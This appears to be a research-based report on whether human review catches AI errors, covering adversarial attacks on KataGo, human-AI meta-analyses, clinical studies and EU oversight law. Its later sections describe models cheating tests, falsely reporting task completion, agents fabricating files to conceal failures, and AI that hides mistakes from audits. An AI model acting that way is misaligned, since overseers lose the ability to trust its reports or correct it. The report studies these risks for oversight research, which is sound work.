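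Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired KataGo, using about half as much computing power as the first time. The adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 17.5% when KataGo searched 100,000. It still used a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attacks it had trained on.

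The other defence was a new kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu suspected that such networks learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

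New attacks beat all three defences:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
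| Nine-round arms race | Elongated ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

*Beyond the Board* (2024) describes the "gift" attack, which does not need a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

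The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version when that version searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Attackers still needed much less computing power than defenders. That adversary used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

Tseng and colleagues think the cause is probably self-play, because programs with different types of network share the weakness. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would fix the weakness. They suggest training programs against a much wider range of attacks, or against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of themselves.

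People generalise across the rings better than the programs do. To a human player, the rings differ only subtly and are about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. A reviewer who knew about the first ring would probably have recognised the later ones, but knowing about rings would not have helped with the gift attack.

### The world's best player in 2026

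The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and there seems to be no published test of the ring attack on later versions. People are still far behind KataGo in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, received a two-stone handicap in each of three games against it. Shin lost the first and won the other two, according to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

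The handicap was worth about 17 points, and Shin won the second game by only four and a half. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Even so, most observers had expected Shin to lose the match. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals when it gives them two stones.

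Shin won by defending his early lead and avoiding fights, and reports of the match don't mention any attempt at a ring. The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by normal means, but an amateur who knew its blind spot could beat an earlier version even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Yangcheng Evening News also observes that when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has already worked out an answer. That assumption is usually right, but it would lead a player to overlook a doomed ring. Someone reviewing a very strong AI can likewise see a real error and decide that the AI must know better.

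### Whether people still add anything to the best programs

A reviewer who knows an AI's blind spot can help without being better than the AI in general. Suppose an AI gets 99,000 of 100,000 cases right, but gets 50 wrong out of 60 cases in a known blind spot. A reviewer who checks only those 60 and judges 90% of them correctly fixes 45 errors and spoils one right answer. The reviewer catches only 4.5% of the AI's errors, but the wrongful-override rate is about 0.001%, far below the limit of about 0.045% at which the reviewer would spoil as many answers as they fix.

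In Go, however, rings are very rare unless someone deliberately creates them. A person helping KataGo would hardly ever need to intervene against an ordinary opponent, but could save almost every game against Pelrine.

People have even less to contribute in chess. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers, and for some years such teams could beat a computer playing alone. By 2017 they no longer could, according to Emanuel's *JAMA* essay. Correspondence players, who have days for each move, are still allowed to use programs, but most games between the leading players now end in draws, so it's hard to tell whether the person contributes anything. If a program plays well enough to draw against any opponent, a human partner has no losing moves to correct but could still introduce some.

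That doesn't rule out a hidden weakness in chess programs, since KataGo had one despite its overwhelming record in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend testing the attack in other games.

### What the search for a weakness needed

Many Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for three years to train and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. They list misjudged rings among the known failures of Go programs, though they learned of the problem only when their adversary used it. Nobody knew that a player could produce it at will, and neither ordinary use nor expert observation had led anyone to fix it. The adversary found the weakness because it won only when KataGo failed. People could then recognise the pattern, explain it in part and use it themselves.

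The experiment shows that this kind of search can find a flaw that users have missed, but the search doesn't necessarily find every flaw. The first adversary found the passing trick and missed the ring, and the ring adversary didn't find the gift attack. Unlike a test with planted errors, the search isn't limited to the kinds of mistake that someone has already thought of.

Such a search is unusually easy to run in Go because the rules are exact, a computer can determine who won each game, and the adversary can play as many games as the researchers can pay for. A hospital can't generate millions of new patients and immediately learn whether each diagnosis was right. Without a reliable way to check answers, an adversary may find cases where the AI only disagrees with a flawed answer key. Some of the apparent errors in fact-checking were disagreements of this kind. Computer code and formal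 proofs are closer to Go because a program can check at least part of the answer.

The adversary also chose its moves to make KataGo fail, while most patients aren't trying to fool the AI that reads their scans. A weakness that appears in 97% of games against such an opponent may almost never appear in ordinary use, so the win rates are a poor estimate of a hospital AI's everyday accuracy. They are more relevant to AI that detects fraud or screens dangerous requests, because people trying to get past it can also search for its failures and exploit them repeatedly.

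## What pooled studies of humans working with AI show

Breast screening, code review and Go differ, so a result from one may not hold for another. Researchers can look for a general pattern with a meta-analysis, in which they average the results of many experiments and look for features that go with better or worse results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Emanuel's *JAMA* essay draws on pooled results of this kind.

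Every experiment had to measure people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some measured accuracy and others error or quality, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The effect size g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. If an AI alone scores 80%, people using it average 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

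The main analysis compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Across 370 results, people with AI did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23, with a plausible range from −0.39 to −0.07). If the standard deviation were 10 points, the gap would be 2.3 points.

### Who was stronger to begin with

The average combines opposite results. In the 121 cases where people were better than the AI, people working with the AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but in the 249 cases where the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

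Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits what a reviewer has to do, since someone who is right on 55% of yes-or-no questions does little better than guessing and has little basis for correcting the AI.

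The overall average therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers chose to run. About two thirds of the 370 results came from tasks on which the AI was stronger. If half had, the same two figures would average about −0.04. A manager who wants to know whether review will help should find out whether people or the AI are better at the task, then look at the results for that case.

### What else the average hides

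These experiments mostly used older AI. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 370 results, 107 came from simple statistical models and 65 from simulated AI whose answers the researchers controlled. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied 164 of the results. They did somewhat worse with AI than other participants did (g = −0.29 against −0.14), though the difference could be due to chance.

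In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments, which produced four results, assigned separate parts of the work to people and AI in advance. In one, an AI learned to classify images and to estimate how well people would classify each one. It classified the images on which it estimated it would do better than people, and people classified the rest. People alone scored 67%, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 84%. So people improved on a stronger AI without reviewing its work. In another experiment, people edited AI-written summaries, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. The average g across the four results was 0.22, but four results are too few to distinguish that from zero.

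Only about 10% of the results came from tasks in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The average g was 0.19 for these tasks and −0.27 for decisions. Checking an AI's answer is a decision, so −0.27 is the relevant figure for most reviewers.

In the same 370 results, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), and the gain was largest (0.74) where the AI alone outperformed people alone. A hospital that compares its doctors only with and without AI would see that gain but miss the loss relative to the better of the two working alone. The 0.64 may be too high, because statistical checks showed signs that journals favour studies in which AI helped people. There were no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

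### Whether people could learn from the results

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers to see what the participants could have learned. In the typical experiment, people made 30 judgements in one session, without practising or being told which answers were right. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online.

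Ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants received feedback, usually the right answer after each case. The reanalysis sorted the results by feedback and by whether the AI explained its answers:

| Conditions | Results | g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

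The overall effect of feedback is uncertain. It is clearer in experiments with explanations, where the data favour a real effect by about 21 to 1. This makes sense if explanations persuade people by default and people need to see some results before they can tell good explanations from bad ones.

But no experiment in the set gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the ten papers may differ from the rest in other ways. In one of the ten, Bansal and colleagues deliberately used AI about as accurate as the participants, which makes it easier for a person and AI together to do better than either alone. The reanalysis adjusted, one at a time, for each feature the original meta-analysis had considered, and the direction of the effect did not change. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback are few, and their plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Agarwal and Moehring's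 fact-checkers also learned the truth after every statement, but got no explanations from the AI, and they scored only 0.2 points above it.

Feedback may also help by leading people to follow a more accurate AI more often, which raises their accuracy even if they never learn to recognise its mistakes. In the three papers that had published data on individual judgements, Berger, Burton and colleagues found that participants gradually came to follow the AI more when it outperformed them and they had useful signals to learn from.

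### Language models and clinical studies

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments with generative AI, extracts the numbers and updates the averages. Their paper *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports its results as of 26 October 2026, from 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. On average, people with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

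The −0.35 is not clearly worse than the earlier −0.23, since the plausible ranges overlap and the figure is −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. It is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, because the rest did not measure the AI alone. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the person added anything to the AI's work.

The newer analysis neither confirms nor overturns the split between cases where people are stronger and cases where the AI is. It reports that people gained much more from AI when the AI was stronger, consistent with the earlier figure of 0.74, but it gives no separate figures for how those pairs compared with the AI alone. Pairs that divided the work did better relative to the AI alone than pairs that did not, though the researchers treat this as a lead to follow up because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

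AI agents can also misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company checked 30 more. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the extracted data.

Reviews of clinical studies have reached similar conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues that pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally helped the clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. If the AI was usually right, seeing its answer early may have helped mainly by making people agree with it, as seems to have happened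 with the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial who saw GPT-4's opinion first.

A larger survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covers 140 studies from 2015 to 2025. Most reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, but the survey found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on short tasks rather than patient outcomes.

### Catch rates behind an accuracy figure

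A pooled accuracy figure shows whether human review did more good than harm, but not how many of the AI's errors people caught, because accuracy also depends on how often they wrongly overrode the AI. In the fake-review experiment, human review lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%. That would happen if people caught none of the AI's errors and changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, or if they caught half of its errors and changed 24% of its right answers to wrong ones. The bird result is more informative, because people had to catch at least 63% of the errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%.

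*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts needed to separate the two rates in seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI, while the studies of spinal X-rays and bowel growths used a real one. The last column gives the highest w at which review would not have lowered the AI's accuracy.

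| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | c | w | Highest w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
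| Fractures on spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

As in the meta-analysis, the results depended on which side was stronger. In the four studies where the AI was stronger, clinicians' review lowered its accuracy, and in the three where clinicians were stronger, the pair was more accurate than either alone. But the change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors people catch. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two thirds of the AI's errors (203 of 306), but their final answers were less accurate than the AI's because they also got 249 of the 1,242 scans it had read correctly wrong. The endoscopists judging growths in the large bowel caught only 42% of the AI's errors, yet their final answers were seven percentage points more accurate than the AI's.

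Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the first four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by trusting the AI too little. When the clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer only 9% to 15% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time.

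An arrangement can raise accuracy while catching fewer of the AI's errors. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to compare ordinary AI advice with a system in which a person and the AI answer independently and a second person decides when they disagree. This system was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 points on average, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It gave the right answer 10.4 points more often than people with AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

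The tie-break is more accurate on average because the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, it keeps about 80 right answers that people with advice would have gotten wrong, and misses about 27 errors that they would have caught. If each missed error did more than three times as much harm as each right answer lost, ordinary advice would be better despite its lower accuracy.

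## Human review as a legal requirement and a safety measure

An organisation that compares arrangements in this way may find that its AI does best with no reviewer, but European Union law will often require one anyway. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, policing and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

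The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, stop the system with a button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. It doesn't mention the opposite mistake, rejecting correct output, which did more damage in several of the clinical studies. It also doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors or a maximum rate for wrongful overrides.

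Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric traits. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, border control, migration and asylum. If two checkers judge independently and each accepts 40% of wrong identifications and 90% of right ones, requiring both to agree lowers those rates to 16% and 81%. This is worthwhile when a false match does much more harm than a missed one. The benefit shrinks if the same resemblance misleads both checkers, and a second crew member made no difference in Skitka's flight experiment.

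Companies don't yet have an official way to show that their oversight is effective. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first date was originally August 2026.

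Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

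A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The ruling is awkward for reviewers of an accurate AI, who will usually make the fewest mistakes if they nearly always follow it, even though their approval will then look like a formality. Frequent overrides would make them look independent but may spoil more right answers than they fix.

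The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention "a formal rather than meaningful safeguard". An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The wider package isn't law yet. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had agreed on a position and were about to start negotiations.

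### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can point to the official who approves each output instead of defending its algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

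Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before adopting it and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it.

The bail study supports Green's doubts about human oversight, since most of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The child-welfare hotline is a partial exception, because staff there investigated many families whose scores were mistakenly low. Whether people can correct an AI system therefore has to be tested for each one. Green's proposal would require agencies to run that test, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight without saying how to measure it.

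Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. They also describe oversight beyond the individual case, in which developers may watch for a decline in a system's performance over many cases, or a hospital compliance officer may order a model retrained in response to patients' reports. Such oversight can work even if the doctor reviewing each case catches very few mistakes.

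Accountability is the weakest part of this reply when the reviewer can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A named official can be required to give reasons, but punishing them for an error they couldn't have noticed doesn't prevent the next one. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

The right to contest a decision is more promising, because appeals change which cases a person reviews. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 loans, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and so do a tenth of the 900 rightly refused. The reviewer then sees 50 wrong refusals and 90 right ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong refusals can overturn up to 22% of the right ones before adding more errors than they fix. If they reviewed all 1,000 refusals, the limit would be 4.4%.

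An applicant can also supply facts that the AI never had, the kind of information that helped the better bail judges. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision and have the time to fight it. Appeals don't correct errors in a person's favour, such as a loan granted to someone who can't repay it.

An algorithm can estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court, but people still have to decide what chance justifies jail, and whether it matters that the defendant has a sick child at home. An official can make those decisions without being better at forecasting than the algorithm. This is a good reason to let people set the rules and grant exceptions, but not to have them redo every forecast, since the weaker bail judges said they put more weight on factors such as race, and their decisions were less accurate and less equal.

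### Errors that survive because reviewers miss them

A law that requires human review treats the AI's errors as accidents. Most errors in the experiments were accidental, though researchers planted some. Reviewing is harder if the process that produces an AI's answers also removes the errors reviewers would notice. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

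Some researchers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Each generation of agents would help produce evidence that the next is safe, and people would gradually hand over more of the work. The result would be an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

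Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much more capable one. People get such questions wrong too, but scientists have usually corrected their mistakes after later experiments exposed them. With these tasks, the first clear sign of a mistake might be a misaligned system already in use.

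One reason an AI's errors may be harder to find than a person's is that developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in its reports, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. If reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 45 and miss 55. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors, reviewers catch only 13 of the remaining 60. The catch rate falls from 45% to 22%, but the number of missed errors also falls, from 55 to 47. If training instead turns those 40 obvious errors into subtle ones, reviewers catch 17 of 100 and miss 83.

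A falling catch rate is a problem only when training disguises errors instead of removing them. Wen and colleagues found that training disguised errors in their experiment, but Chandna and colleagues criticized its set-up, so it is unclear how often ordinary training has this effect.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI to make alien mistakes, which people would be unlikely to make and reviewers would not think to look for. In their example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Experiments support this concern only partly, because such mistakes may be hard to anticipate and still be among the easiest to judge. Users of KataGo went years without discovering that its misjudgement of rings could be exploited, but a novice can recognise a doomed ring once someone points it out. People in the study by Shi and colleagues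 also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than another AI did.

There is better evidence that volume strains reviewers. At the company that doubled its output of code, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, though the study doesn't show that more serious errors got through.

Another difficulty is combining many results. If ten AI-written papers each double the odds that a new model is safe, a reader who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent would put the odds at 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But if all ten depend on one assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it is false and the papers provide no evidence, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 5%. That is some fifty times higher, even though no reviewer would find an error in any single paper. This is the radiologists' double counting on a larger scale.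 AI-written papers may share more hidden assumptions than people's do, because agents built on the same model have the same training. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's, but nobody has measured this for alignment research.

The last steps of the argument are untested. No experiment has examined whether a safety assessment written by AI would look sound but be wrong, or whether future arguments will be beyond human understanding. However, the organisers of First Proof found some AI proofs nearly impossible to check. Bowkis and colleagues also cite misbehaviour by recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

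Mitchell and colleagues describe how reviewers' fatigue could make the problem worse. A tired user approves an agent's plan because it reads well. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the next version on it. The agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make users check even less. There is evidence for parts of this loop, such as the rising approval rates on GitHub, but nobody has shown the whole loop in a working product. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures from their users, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what a user never opens could hide a failure there.

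### Evidence for the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen ways to support reviewers but test none of them. Some have evidence from elsewhere.

Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a popular suggestion, does little by itself to protect them from its mistakes. Radiologists in Pesapane's study followed altered advice almost as often when they judged first as when they did not. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues ended up slightly less accurate when they answered first, although the AI's opinion could still change their answers. People who commit to an answer first also tend to keep it when it is wrong and the AI is right.

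The benefits are larger when the first judgement is used for something other than letting the same person reconsider. The German safety net prompted radiologists to look again only after they had read the images themselves, and it led them to cancers they had missed. Sending disagreements to a second person also raised accuracy in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, though it caught fewer of the AI's errors than ordinary advice did. Recorded first judgements also show an organisation how accurate its reviewers are without AI, which it needs to know to tell whether they can still help.

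Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. The GitHub records left open whether reviewers approved more code because it deserved approval or because they had stopped looking, and planted errors could have settled this. Reviewers may also improve when they learn their results. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more of the silent defects after seeing theirs, though some of the improvement may have come from practice.

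Measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Narrowing that to ten points either way takes about 90 planted errors per reviewer, and a hospital would have to remove each one before it reached a patient's file. Frequent planted errors also make mistakes seem more common than they are, so reviewers may look harder than usual and distrust more correct answers. The organisation should therefore also count how often reviewers wrongly override the AI's ordinary output.

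Tests with planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Like the Go adversary, the agent would look for whatever the reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know how they are measured may work to satisfy the measure.

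The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. People lose concentration when little happens, as Bainbridge pointed out, and programmers who caught a silent defect had spent longer on the task, on average, than those who missed it. But spending the same amount of time doesn't guarantee that people catch as many mistakes, since the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted more errors without spending any less time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, but the recommendation is not based on trials with people who review AI. There is better evidence for giving reviewers fewer cases through selective automation, which saved time and slightly raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiment.

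Selective automation leaves the accepted answers unchecked, so a random sample of them needs to be audited. Audits can estimate how often the AI is wrong, but they are bad at finding rare errors. If auditors recognise every error and find none in 300 accepted answers, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. If they recognise only 40% of errors, it could be as high as 2.5%. Auditors can avoid missing errors in this way by waiting for the outcome. Warren and colleagues had more than three years of later diagnoses, without which they could not have counted the cancers that the London arbitrators had dismissed.

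Random audits are particularly useful against an AI that hides its mistakes. If auditors draw the sample only after the AI has finished its work, it can't steer its errors towards answers they won't inspect, though it can still make errors that they read and miss. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's account of what it did with the raw log of its actions, so an auditor doesn't have to judge whether the account sounds plausible.

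### Letting another AI do the reviewing

AI could also do the reviewing. AI reviewers already find many bugs in code and errors in mathematical proofs, but the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues lack such clear answers. People's verdicts on these tasks are unreliable, so a developer can't simply train an AI reviewer on them. Bowkis and colleagues consider training AI on easier tasks instead, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the skill carries over to the harder ones. But nobody can confirm that it has carried over without a way to judge the harder tasks.

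One proposal is to test AI on finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ended, so that researchers have the right answers but the model wasn't trained on them. Suppose a laboratory collected 100 pairs of such projects and asked an AI which project in each pair had turned out better. Guessing would usually give a score between 40 and 60, so the AI would need to score well over 60 before the laboratory had reason to rely on it. An AI that passed might still be a bad judge of research on much more capable systems, because there are no finished projects on those to test it with.

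Another approach, scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person decides a single point that the dispute depends on. Other methods split a question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions are sufficient, because some parts will still require judgement and because the answers will depend on one another in ways that are hard to allow for when combining them. The experiment by Xu and colleagues gives these doubts some support, since splitting failed completely on questions about suspicious AI behaviour.
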